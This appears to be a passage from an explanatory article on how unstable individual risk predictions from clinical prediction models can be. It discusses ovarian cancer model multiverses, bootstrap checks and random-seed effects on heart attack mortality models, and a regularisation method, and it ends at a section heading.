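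AUROC is less sensitive because, as Riley and colleagues explain, it summarises all patients together. It depends on how the model ranks pairs of patients, and an error of 0.05 almost never reverses the order of two patients with event rates of 0.80 and 0.05. The same error often reverses two patients with rates of 0.12 and 0.10, but when exactly one of them has the event, it is the patient with the higher rate 55% of the time. Reversing them therefore lowers the chance of a correct ranking only from 55% to 45%.

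RU also penalises mistakes about patients near the threshold only lightly. For a patient with event rate r, a wrong decision at threshold t reduces net benefit by |r − t|/(1 − t). At a threshold of 0.10, wrongly withholding advanced surgery from a woman whose event rate is 0.12 reduces it by 0.022, so 45 such mistakes would reduce it as much as one missed malignant tumour. A small prediction error is also most likely to change the decision for patients near the threshold.

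The Brier score averages the effect of errors over all patients, so it can also hide large errors in a minority. If the standard deviation is 0.15 for one patient in ten and 0.02 for the other nine, the Brier score rises by 0.0026, almost the same as when the standard deviation is 0.05 for everyone.

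## The 59,400 ovarian cancer models

Chance in which patients are used for training is only one reason why two models can give the same woman different risks. Barreñada and colleagues built 59,400 models that predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the training patients, the statistical method, the way of measuring the predictors and the hospital that supplied the data. They applied every model to the same 100 women in Leuven, Belgium, and recorded how much each woman's predicted risk varied. They did this with three sizes of training set to see which differences disappear with more data.

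### Estimation, model and applicability uncertainty

Barreñada and colleagues first separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a patient will have the event, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the best possible model. They divide epistemic uncertainty into three types.

Estimation uncertainty exists because a model learns from a limited number of patients. It shrinks as the sample grows, and an ordinary confidence interval measures it.

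Model uncertainty exists because nobody knows the best way to build a model. A team has to choose a model type, candidate predictors and many technical settings, and other competent teams would choose differently.

Applicability uncertainty concerns the setting in which a team collects its data or uses its model. Hospitals may define or measure a predictor differently, or be missing different test results, which creates data uncertainty. Their patients and treatments also differ, which creates population uncertainty.

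Researchers contribute to all three types of uncertainty because their knowledge and habits vary. Systematic reviews often find practices that statisticians discourage, such as splitting a continuous predictor into "high" and "low". A confidence interval is calculated with the modelling choices, measurements and population held fixed, so it covers only estimation uncertainty. Readers normally see just one finished model, so they do not see the other types.

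### The preferred recipe and its variations

The data came from 1,122 women who had surgery at University Hospitals Leuven between 1999 and 2015. Barreñada and colleagues set 100 of them aside as test patients and kept the other 1,022 for training.

Their preferred method was logistic regression with six predictors: age, CA-125, the tumour's largest diameter, its proportion of solid tissue, whether there were tumours on both ovaries, and whether the tumour had papillary projections (small growths on its inner wall) with blood flow. Each of the four continuous predictors used a spline with two weights, so the model had ten weights plus an intercept. A standard sample size calculation gave a minimum of 359 patients, so even the smallest training size in the experiment, 400, was large enough by that standard.

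Each model took five steps:

1. Draw a random training sample, with replacement.
2. Fill in the missing CA-125 values, which 31% of the women lacked, by predicting them from the other five predictors.
3. Fit the model.
4. Fill in the missing CA-125 values of the test patients in the same way.
5. Calculate a predicted risk for each of the 100 test patients.

Barreñada and colleagues then changed the recipe in every combination of the following ways:

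| Type of uncertainty | What they varied | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27 forms of logistic regression and 6 tree-based models | 33 |
| Data | Tumour measurements from diameters or volumes (2), combined with ways of handling missing CA-125 (3) | 6 |
| Population | Training patients from Leuven, Malmö (Sweden) or Rome | 3 |
| Estimation | Random training samples | 100 |

The first three rows give 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 recipes, and 100 samples for each recipe give 59,400 models at each training size. The three training sizes of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 bring the total to 178,200 models.

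The 27 regressions combine five treatments of the continuous predictors, three ways of selecting predictors, and the presence or absence of a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards 0. The five treatments were a straight line, a spline, a set of power curves called fractional polynomials, a cut at the median, and a cut into four groups. The researchers did not use the penalty with fractional polynomials, so there are 27 combinations instead of 30. The six tree-based models were three random forests and three versions of XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it.

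No hospital had 10,000 women to draw from, so Barreñada and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial patients per hospital with synthpop, a program that learns the distribution of each variable and the relations between variables. The 100 test patients were always real.

### The 95% range and decision uncertainty

Two measures describe how predictions for one woman vary across the models. The 95% range is the 97.5th percentile of her predicted risks minus the 2.5th percentile. Decision uncertainty (DU) is the share of models that put her on the minority side of the decision threshold, here 0.10. If 70 of 100 models give her a risk of at least 0.10 and 30 give her less, her DU is 0.30. DU is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

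The two measures can give opposite rankings of how uncertain two women's predictions are. Suppose the models give one woman risks spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.95. Her 95% range is 0.43, but her DU is 0 because all of these risks indicate advanced surgery. If another woman's risks are spread evenly between 0.07 and 0.13, her 95% range is only 0.06, but her DU is 0.5.

If a woman's DU is d, two models chosen at random put her risk on opposite sides of the threshold with probability 2d(1 − d), which is never less than d. If the average DU is 0.11, the two models' predictions will fall on opposite sides of the threshold for 11 to 20 of the 100 women, on average.

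### More data helps only with one recipe

The upper half of this table shows models that followed the preferred recipe and differed only in their training samples. The lower half shows all 59,400 models at each size.

| What varied | Training patients | Mean AUROC | Mean ECI | Median RU | Mean 95% range | Mean DU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
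| | 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Everything | 400 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| | 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

For a given recipe, the 95% range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as expected from statistical theory, so it is about five times narrower with 10,000 training patients than with 400. AUROC and the ECI barely change. A hospital that saw only these two scores could not tell the two models apart, even though the individual risks from the smaller training set are much less reliable. With 400 training patients, the 95% range for one test patient was 0.65, and for another patient about half the models recommended advanced surgery.

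When everything varied, the same increase in data narrowed the mean range only from 0.46 to 0.39. The latter is about ten times the range for one recipe at 10,000 patients. For one woman the range reached 0.98, so some models gave her a risk of at most 0.02 and others a risk of at least 0.98.

Extra patients make each recipe's estimates more precise, but they don't bring the estimates of different recipes closer together. For example, the share of malignant tumours was 23% in Malmö, 37% in Leuven and 51% in Rome. If malignant tumours looked alike in all three cities, and benign ones did too, a woman given a risk of 0.10 by a perfect Malmö model would be given a risk of 0.28 by a perfect Rome model. Adding more patients from Malmö would not close that gap.

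Models trained in different cities can therefore disagree and both be right about their own patients. But when models trained on the same population disagree here, they can't both be right, because all 59,400 use the same six predictors.

### Regression and tree-based models

Barreñada and colleagues also measured estimation uncertainty for a tuned random forest and a tuned XGBoost model, meaning that a search procedure picked their settings. Each cell gives the mean 95% range, then the mean DU:

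| Training patients | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22, 0.06 | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.31, 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.19, 0.07 | 0.20, 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.17, 0.06 | 0.14, 0.05 |

The mean AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93 in all nine cases, so it doesn't reflect the difference. If the tree-based models had followed the 1/√n rule, their ranges at 10,000 patients would have been about 0.05 and 0.06. By the same rule, a random forest trained on 10,000 patients was about as unstable as a logistic regression trained on 700.

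A likely explanation is that the logistic regression always estimates the same ten weights, whereas a tree-based model can use additional patients to make finer splits. Steyerberg (2026), one of the researchers, states in the conference slides *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions* that, as a general rule, more complicated modelling strategies need more patients.

The choice of settings mattered more for tree-based models too. At 10,000 patients, the six tree-based recipes gave a mean 95% range of 0.13, against 0.11 for the 27 regressions, and comparing only six models tends to understate the spread. The scores differed more sharply: every regression had an RU of at least 0.02, while the worst tree-based model had an RU of −1.37 and an AUROC of 0.84.

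### Whether these models perform well

Barreñada and colleagues conclude that individual risks can be very uncertain even when models perform very well at the population level, with high discrimination, good calibration and clinical utility. The AUROC supports the claim of high discrimination, but the estimated calibration index and relative utility are weaker than that description suggests.

The mean ECI of 0.09 to 0.11 is about the same as the 0.105 that Van Calster and colleagues reported for ADNEX before recalibration, apparently on the same scale. Few people would call that uncorrected model well calibrated.

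Overfitting is not the main cause, because the ECI of the preferred recipe stayed at 0.11 as the training data grew. With 10,000 training patients it varied only between 0.10 and 0.13. The test patients are a more likely cause. Of the 100 women, 49 had a malignant tumour, compared with 37% in the hospital's training data. Steyerberg's slides describe the test set as a random draw, which would contain that many malignant tumours only about 1% of the time. If the surplus tumours looked like the other malignant ones, a correct risk of 0.10 for Leuven patients would correspond to an event rate of about 0.15 in the test set. The small number of test patients also raises the ECI. Some of the poor calibration therefore comes from the test set and might disappear with other women from the same hospital.

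RU is even more sensitive to the test set. With 51 benign tumours and a threshold of 0.10, its short form becomes

RU = (TN − 9 × FN) / 51

One more missed cancer lowers RU by 9/51, or 0.18, which is also the median RU of all the models trained on 10,000 patients. A model that spares 27 women an unnecessary operation but misses two cancers has this median RU. A third missed cancer would reduce its RU to zero, making it no better than advanced surgery for everyone. The standard error of such a model's RU is about 0.25, so its RU could easily be negative in another 100 women.

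The median RU of 0.05 for the preferred recipe at 400 patients corresponds to two or three spared operations among the 100 women, and some of those models had an RU as low as −0.61. This evidence is too weak to show that the model is useful at 400 patients, although Barreñada and colleagues take the positive median as a sign that it is useful at every training size.

The high share of malignant tumours probably made RU lower than it would be in ordinary practice. If the model in the example had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where 37% of tumours were malignant, its RU would be 0.31 instead of 0.18.

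These doubts weaken the argument about individual patients less than they may seem to. To show that group scores can hide instability, the models need similar scores, but not necessarily excellent ones. However, many of the models did not have similar scores, which is a problem for the argument.

### Which comparisons still support the conclusion

The researchers kept every model in the pool, however bad. With 400 training patients, AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, the ECI from almost 0 to 0.93 and RU from −2.2 to 0.82. No hospital that tested a model with an RU of −2.2 would use it, because such a model might, for instance, spare 32 women an operation but miss 16 of the 49 cancers.

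Some published models use discouraged practices, so a pool like this shows how much the models researchers might produce can differ. But the mean range of 0.39 can't show how much predictions differ among models with good scores, because it also includes predictions from models with bad scores.

Comparisons in which only one thing varied are more informative. The first four rows of the next table cover logistic regression alone, and all rows are for 10,000 training patients:

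| What varied | Models compared | AUROC | ECI | RU | Mean 95% range | Widest 95% range | Mean DU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 100 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Form of the regression | 27 | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Measurements and missing data | 6 | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
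| Hospital | 3 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.16 | −0.10 to 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Everything, with tree-based models | 59,400 | 0.83 to 0.98 | under 0.01 to 0.55 | −1.5 to 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The second row is the strongest evidence that good scores can hide unstable individual predictions. All of these regressions did better than giving every woman advanced surgery, though some only barely, and their AUROC and ECI were close together. But a woman's estimated risk typically varied by 0.11 depending on how the team treated the continuous predictors and whether it dropped some of them. For one woman the range was 0.44, and another's estimated risk was above the threshold in about half of the models and below it in the rest.

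The effect on decisions is clearest in the hospital row. With three models, a woman's DU can only be 0 or 1/3, so an average of 0.08 means that for about a quarter of the women, one hospital's model gave the opposite advice from the other two. The three models were built with the same recipe and the same number of patients, and had almost the same AUROC.

The row for measurements and missing data needs more caution. One of the three methods for handling a missing CA-125 value fills in the median of the women with the same diagnosis. A doctor can't do this for a new patient, whose diagnosis is still unknown. If Barreñada and colleagues used the known diagnoses of the 26 test patients without a CA-125 result, the filled-in values contained information about the diagnosis the models were predicting. That would help explain why the AUROC reached 0.98 for random forests when the measurements and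 missing data varied, but never exceeded 0.95 when only the type and form of the model varied. Part of the variation in this row, and in the whole pool, would then come from a method that doctors can't use.

Each of these rows covers only one source of variation, so the combined range for logistic regression must be wider than 0.11. Taking the square root of the sum of the squares of the four mean ranges, as for independent errors, gives about 0.18. The true figure is probably higher, because a 95% range calculated from three models is on average only about 40% as wide as one from many models with the same spread, and one from six models is about 60% as wide. Correcting for this gives roughly 0.3. The correction assumes bell-shaped variation, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the tree-based models don't account for most of the 0.39.

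*Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* (2023) gives a more direct test by comparing several types of algorithm with similar net benefit at the 0.10 threshold. Depending on which two models were compared, between 3% and 30% of patients fell on opposite sides of that threshold. The figure was lowest for XGBoost and a neural network, both using CA-125, and highest for a neural network and a support vector machine (another machine learning method), both without it. The models' estimated probabilities of a benign tumour often differed by more than 0.2 for the same patient.

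### Synthetic patients and other limits

All the results for 2,000 and 10,000 training patients depend on the synthetic data. Barreñada and colleagues checked these data by fitting the preferred model separately to the real and synthetic data from Leuven. The weights were similar for tumours on both ovaries (0.70 real, 0.62 synthetic) and for papillary blood flow (2.05 and 2.22), but differed more for the curved terms. The two weights for CA-125, for example, were 0.64 and 0.10 in the real data and 0.30 and 0.86 in the synthetic data, although different pairs of weights can describe fairly similar curves. The program also reproduced the proportion of solid tissue imperfectly, but the researchers judged that this had little effect on the models.

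A rerun on real patients with samples of 400 gave nearly the same results as the synthetic data, with a mean 95% range of 0.46 and a mean DU of 0.11 for the whole pool. Two samples of 400 from the 1,022 Leuven women share about a third of their patients. According to an appendix to the study, this overlap makes the models look too similar, but the tables show hardly any sign of this effect.

Each hospital's 100,000 synthetic patients are modelled on only about 1,000 real ones, so they reproduce any chance patterns in the real records, which drawing 10,000 synthetic patients doesn't remove. By the 1/√n rule, chance differences between samples of 1,000 women would produce a 95% range of about 0.14, or about 0.06 in a comparison of only three models. Part of the 0.11 in the hospital row is therefore probably sampling error from the original records rather than a real difference between cities.

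Barreñada and colleagues list several other limitations and argue that most of them make the study underestimate uncertainty. They could vary the measurements and the hospitals only as far as their data allowed. They used the same six predictors throughout and tried fewer variations of the tree-based models than of the regressions. They also chose a condition that models predict well, and instability may be greater where AUROC is lower.

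Malignancy was common among these women, so the results may overstate how much predictions would vary for a rare event. Predicted risks have less room to vary when nearly all of them are close to 0. Even a narrow range can change decisions, though, if the threshold lies within it.

The list omits the poor models in the pool, which also raise the headline figures. Barreñada and colleagues posted the predicted risks from all the models online, so anyone can measure this effect by removing the models with an RU of 0 or less, or those with an ECI above a chosen limit, and recalculating the 95% range and DU for the rest.

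## Heart attack deaths predicted after resampling and reseeding

The ovarian cancer experiment used synthetic patients for its larger training sets, and its event was common, with 37% of the tumours in the Leuven data malignant. GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks in the early 1990s, avoids both problems. Its public dataset covers 40,830 real patients, of whom 2,851 (7.0%) died within 30 days. That is enough for researchers to build models on two different groups of 500 patients and compare both with a model built on the full dataset.

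*Equally valid models gave divergent predictions for mortality in acute myocardial infarction* (Steyerberg, Eijkemans and colleagues, 2005) was an early comparison of five logistic regression models on all 40,830 of these patients. Three models came from earlier studies, and two were built on the GUSTO-I data. The paper sorted the predicted risks into categories and measured agreement between models with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most pairs of models had a kappa below 0.6, although the AUROCs were 0.76 to 0.78 for the older models and about 0.82 for the two newer ones.

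Part of this disagreement probably arose because the older models' risks were too high on average, which a new intercept would correct. The models also used different predictors and came from different populations, so the comparison can't show how much two models would disagree if they differed only in which patients happened to be in the training data.

### The bootstrap check

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, set out a way for developers to measure that kind of disagreement with the data they already have. It uses the same redrawing of patients as internal validation, but keeps every patient's predicted risks instead of averaging the scores:

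1. Use the finished model to calculate a predicted risk for each patient in its training data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size from those patients, with replacement.
3. Repeat the whole model-building process on the sample, including any selection of predictors and tuning of settings.
4. Use the new model to calculate a predicted risk for every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 bootstrap models.
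6. Store each patient's original risk next to the risks from all the bootstrap models.
7. Plot and summarise the spread.

The bootstrap samples must be as large as the original, because instability depends on sample size. Step 3 is just as important, because if a team tried several sets of predictors and then bootstrapped only the formula they chose, the check would miss the instability caused by the search.

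The main graph, the prediction instability plot, shows each patient's original predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the risks from the bootstrap models on the vertical axis. A stable model gives a thin band along the diagonal. Lines at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles mark the same 95% range that Barreñada and colleagues used.

The main number is the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE). For patient i, with an original risk pᵢ and risks p₁ᵢ to p_Bᵢ from B bootstrap models, it is

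MAPEᵢ = (1/B) × Σ |p_bᵢ − pᵢ|

Suppose a patient's original risk is 0.12 and five bootstrap models give 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.30. These differ from the original by 0.07, 0.04, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.18, so their mean difference, the MAPE, is 0.068. If the bootstrap risks are normally distributed around the original one, the width of the 95% range is about 4.9 times the MAPE, which allows a rough comparison with the ovarian cancer models.

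Riley and Collins propose the classification instability index, the share of bootstrap models that classify a patient differently from the original model at a given decision threshold. In the example, it is 2/5 at a threshold of 0.10. The index equals decision uncertainty (DU) when the original model agrees with most of the bootstrap models and 1 − DU otherwise, so it can exceed 0.5.

Nobody knows a patient's true risk, so MAPE measures the original model's error as if the bootstrap models were right. A low MAPE doesn't mean that a model is good. A model that ignored every predictor and gave all patients the prevalence in its training sample would have a MAPE of about 0.007 when trained on 752 GUSTO-I patients, lower than that of any useful model trained on that many patients.

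### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels at which predictions can be stable, from the whole population down to one patient. They illustrate them with a simulation in which half the population has the event and one real predictor determines the risk. In each of 1,000 rounds they drew a new training sample, added ten noise variables, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which pulls weights towards 0 and drops some predictors entirely. They then applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 people. With 100 training patients, the results were:

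| Level | What should stay the same | Variation across the 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mean | The average predicted risk | 0.42 to 0.58 in 95% of models |
| 2. Distribution | The spread of predicted risks across the population | Noticeably different shapes, and calibration curves that vary widely |
| 3. Subgroups | The average risk in a group, here people with low values of the real predictor | Mostly 0.1 to 0.3 |
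| 4. Individuals | The risk of one person, here with a true risk of about 0.5 | 0.14 to 0.85 |

The standard sample size calculation gives a minimum of 385 patients in this setting. At that size, the mean and the calibration curves stabilized, but individual risks still varied widely. Even with 5,000 training patients, the predictions for a person with a true risk of 0.5 could be about 0.1 too high or too low. Riley and Collins explain that the calculation targets the first two levels and does not guarantee the others, so a model developed with the recommended minimum can still be unreliable for individual patients.

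### Heart attack models built on small samples

Riley and Collins then applied the bootstrap check to GUSTO-I, using seven predictors: sex, age, high blood pressure before the heart attack, low blood pressure, a fast heartbeat, an earlier heart attack, and the number of abnormal leads on the electrocardiogram. Their results show how sample size and method affect the average MAPE:

| Model | Training patients | Deaths | Average MAPE |
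|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 40,830 | 2,851 | 0.003 |
| Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 300 | 21 | 0.030 |
| Logistic regression, 7 predictors and 20 noise variables | 752 | 53 | 0.038 |
| Lasso, 7 predictors and 20 noise variables | 752 | 53 | 0.029 |
| Lasso, 7 predictors | 752 | 53 | 0.019 |
| Random forest, default settings | 752 | 53 | 0.047 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 | 53 | 0.019 |
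| Random forest, shallow trees, with 300 of the patients kept back for recalibration | 752 | 53 | 0.045 |

These averages look small because the average risk is only 0.07 and most patients have a low risk with little room to vary. Predictions varied much more for patients at higher risk. With 300 training patients, a patient with an original risk of 0.5 had bootstrap risks from 0.1 to 0.8. Even with 752 patients and seven predictors, which meets the recommended minimum, a patient with an original risk of 0.4 had a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.6.

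The lasso, which developers often choose for small datasets, reduced but did not remove the instability that the noise variables caused. It kept some noise variables and dropped some important predictors, and the variables it selected changed from one bootstrap sample to the next.

The random forest results depended heavily on the settings. With the software's defaults, the trees could grow to any depth, and a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.1 had bootstrap risks between 0 and 0.5. Limiting the trees to a depth of three made the forest as stable as the lasso. Using a search procedure to choose the settings was less stable than either fixed choice, because the search found different settings in different samples.

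Developers often follow the advice to hold back some patients for recalibrating a random forest, because its risks tend to be miscalibrated. In the last row, this left 452 patients for building the forest and only 300 for recalibrating it, and the average MAPE more than doubled. When data are scarce, recalibration can make individual risks less reliable, even though it is meant to improve calibration for the group.

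Predictions from the lasso model with seven predictors were also somewhat less stable for women than for men, with an average MAPE of 0.027 versus 0.017. Riley and Collins think this may be because the model predicted slightly higher risks for women, and higher predicted risks tend to vary more. They saw no immediate concern about fairness, but the gap could be much larger for a group with few patients in the training data.

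### A steady AUROC and unsteady patients

In their article on the "multiverse" of models that different samples could have produced, Riley and colleagues compared the group score with the individual risks. They added systolic blood pressure as an eighth predictor, fitted one lasso model to all the GUSTO-I patients and another to a random 500 of them, and ran the bootstrap check on each using 500 bootstrap models.

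| | 40,830 training patients | 500 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| AUROC of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average MAPE | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Largest MAPE for any patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| Bootstrap risks for a patient with an original risk of 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | about 0 to 0.8 |

The model built on 500 patients has the higher AUROC, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would prefer it. Its lead is probably only optimism from scoring the model on the small sample used to train it. When Riley and colleagues applied the bootstrap models to the 500 original patients, 95% of the AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.82.

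That range shows that the models rank these 500 patients about equally well, but it is a poor guide to how well they would rank new patients. A bootstrap sample contains on average about 63% of the original patients, so each model was tested largely on patients it had learned from.

Bootstrap risks as far from the original as 0.8, the top of the range, must have been rare, because no patient had a MAPE above 0.14. By the rule of thumb above, the average MAPE of 0.023 corresponds to a 95% range of about 0.11, compared with a mean range of 0.22 for the preferred ovarian cancer recipe with 400 training patients. Narrower ranges are expected for a rarer event, but an error of a given size is more serious when the average risk is 0.07.

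At a decision threshold of 0.10, some patients with an original predicted risk of 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance that another model would put them below the threshold. In the full dataset, only patients with original risks very close to 0.10 had a noticeable chance of crossing it.

Riley and colleagues advise developers to aim for a low MAPE when planning a study's size, for example below 0.02, and to consider not building a model if there are too few data and nobody can collect more. The 500 patients had about four deaths for each predictor weight, against a recommended minimum of about seven. Riley and colleagues also note that bootstrap samples from a small or unrepresentative dataset may understate how much models would vary in the real population, and that resampling cannot show what would happen in another country or hospital.

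### New samples or new random seeds

Researchers can avoid the first of these limits by drawing separate training samples from a very large dataset. A 2026 experiment did this with GUSTO-I and also tested the effect of the random seed, which the bootstrap check doesn't isolate. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and adjusts them using small batches of patients in random order. The seed is a number that determines both the starting weights and the order. Two teams with the same patients, network and settings can therefore end up with different models if their seeds differ.

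The researchers retrained each type of model 100 times in two ways. In the first, every model had a new random training sample. In the second, the sample stayed the same and only the random seed changed. They used training sets of 500 and 5,000 patients and applied all the models to the same 10,000 test patients.

For each test patient, they measured the width of the interval that holds most of the patient's predicted risks, which is the same as the 95% range. They also measured the decision flip rate, which is how often retraining moves the patient across the decision threshold. The flip rate equals DU if each model is compared with the majority, and is up to twice DU if models are compared in pairs. A flip rate of 0.11 therefore means a DU of 0.11 in the first case and about 0.06 in the second.

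Before turning to real patients, the researchers simulated data from a logistic regression with three real predictors and two noise variables, so that they knew everyone's true risk. For people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the average 95% ranges were:

| Model | Weights | New samples of 500 | New samples of 5,000 | New seeds only, same 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 6 | 0.260 | 0.081 | 0 |
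| Logistic regression, fitted in random batches | 6 | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.083 |
| Logistic regression with curves and interactions | 21 | 0.407 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 281 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.107 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 0.491 | 0.154 | 0.137 |

In the researchers' own results for 500 patients, new seeds caused much less instability in the neural networks than new training samples did, which contradicts their conclusion that the two cause about the same amount. In the larger network, seeds caused a range of 0.137, a little over a quarter of the 0.491 caused by resampling, and the proportion was the same in the smaller network. Variance depends on the square of the range, so seeds caused only about 8% as much variance as resampling.

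The claim is more plausible for 5,000 patients. The larger network's range from resampling fell to 0.154, close to what seeds alone had caused with 500. Extra patients reduce sampling error much more than they reduce the randomness of training. Among people with a true risk between 0.5 and 0.6, near the simulation's decision threshold of about 0.53, the larger network's flip rate from seeds alone rose from 0.083 with 500 training patients to 0.111 with 5,000. The smaller network's rate fell only from 0.099 to 0.079. With 500 patients, changing the seed sometimes changed the decision for people with true risks between 0.2 and 0.8, but with 5,000 it did so almost only for those between 0.4 and 0.6.

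Logistic regression can also be unstable across seeds, depending on how it is fitted. It has one best set of weights for a given dataset, and the standard fitting method finds it every time, so the seed makes no difference. But the same regression fitted in random batches had a flip rate of 0.134 with 5,000 patients, higher than either neural network. A better fitting method removes this instability in a regression but not in a neural network, because many sets of weights fit about equally well there.

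The simulation is a limited test of the networks because its data came from a logistic regression, so the simplest model had the correct formula and the networks' flexibility couldn't help them. A narrow range of predicted risks across seeds also doesn't mean that those risks are right, because all 100 models were trained on the same sample, with the same chance patterns.

### What the seed experiment found in heart attack patients

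The researchers used GUSTO-I to compare a logistic regression with a neural network that had 34,381 weights. The network's predicted risks varied more than the regression's in every condition, whether the samples or the seeds changed. The variation was largest among patients at high risk. The decision threshold was about 0.07, so many of these patients stayed above the threshold for treatment even when their predicted risk changed a lot. A doctor who used the model only to decide whom to treat would rarely notice the variation, but one who told a patient "your risk is 0.35" could be reporting a number that depends on the seed.

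The researchers describe the two models as equally good by the usual group scores. One of those scores is accuracy, the share of patients whose outcome the model classifies correctly, which was 0.92 or 0.93 for both models in every condition. But 93% of the patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would also give an accuracy of 0.93. These accuracies are therefore not evidence that either model can tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones, or that the two models are equally good.

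The other score in the comparison is log-loss, the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to what actually happened), where lower is better. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.23. Giving every patient a risk of 0.07 would score about 0.25, so the models improved on that by only 0.02 to 0.04. With 500 patients and changing seeds, the regression scored 0.22 and the network 0.23. That 0.01 gap is perhaps a third of the regression's improvement over giving every patient the same risk. The network may therefore have been somewhat worse as well as less stable. If so, part of its variation was ordinary poor fit, which a sensitive group score could detect.

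### Seeds in health records and medical images

Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) had found the same effect in larger models. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, they repeatedly trained the same deep learning models on the same electronic health records to predict events in outpatients. The overall scores stayed stable, but the results for individual patients differed significantly.

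Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tested this on medical images. For each combination of five kinds of image, including chest and abdominal scans and photographs of blood cells, and four types of network, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Their measure of agreement is based on the probability that two randomly chosen models give a patient the same diagnosis, so it falls as the flip rate rises. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

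Lockfisch and colleagues found that only two of the 1,000 models were significantly less accurate than the best model in their group, and they took this as a sign that the models are equally valid. But accuracy varied by up to 16% within one group. The test probably used too few images to detect such differences, so some of the "equally valid" models may have been clearly worse.

The larger network was less stable in the simulation, but a larger network was more stable on two of the five kinds of image they tested. They trained a network with 5.3 million weights and a related one with 19.5 million. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 10 and 13 points. On the other three kinds of image, accuracy and agreement hardly changed.

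The results are consistent if disagreement between networks depends on their accuracy. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in well-calibrated groups of networks, two networks disagree at a rate about equal to their error rate. Extra capacity that helps a network learn real patterns reduces both rates. In the simulation there was nothing more to learn, so extra capacity only gave the network more ways to fit noise. Predicting death from seven or eight bedside measurements is probably closer to the simulation than to reading a scan.

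### Training a network to agree with its alternatives

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, try to build stability into the training itself. They first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples. They then train a final network on the original data with an added penalty for disagreeing with the bootstrap networks:

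training loss = usual loss + (λ/N) × Σ (average over bootstrap networks of |ln p_bᵢ − ln pᵢ|)

Here pᵢ is the final network's risk for patient i, p_bᵢ is the risk from a bootstrap network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty uses logarithms, it is the same for a change from 0.01 to 0.02 as for a change from 0.2 to 0.4.

They measured how far each network's predicted risks were from the median of the risks predicted by the bootstrap networks. On GUSTO-I the average distance was 0.059 for a network trained in the usual way and 0.019 for the penalised one, with no substantive difference in AUROC. The average distance fell by less in two other datasets, from 0.088 to 0.057 for heart disease in the Framingham study and from 0.092 to 0.071 for seriously ill hospital patients.

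Averaging the predictions of the 200 bootstrap networks gave the smallest distance of all. Matijevic and Yau still prefer a single network because it is easier to explain. The networks in the average rely on the predictors differently. In the Framingham data, the two blood pressure readings ranked as the most important predictors in one network and last in others.

The improvement on GUSTO-I is less impressive than it looks, partly because the baseline, the ordinary network, is odd. The average distance of 0.059 is almost as large as the average risk of 0.07, and 87% of the ordinary network's risks were significantly far from the bootstrap median. About 5% would be typical if it were just another network of the same kind. Something other than chance in the sample, such as a difference in how long the networks trained, probably set it apart.

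The second reason is that the penalty pushes a network towards the bootstrap networks, and the measure is how close it gets to them. Those networks all come from one dataset. If another team collected its own patients, its bootstrap networks would have a different median, and its penalised network would be pushed towards that median instead. Averaging or penalising should remove much of the variation due to seeds, but Riley and colleagues point out that the number of patients in the training data limits every method. To show that the penalty makes predictions agree between teams, Matijevic and Yau would have to repeat the whole procedure on separate samples and compare the final networks. GUSTO-I, with 40,830 patients, is large enough for this.

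## Thrombosis and cardiovascular risk predicted by different algorithms

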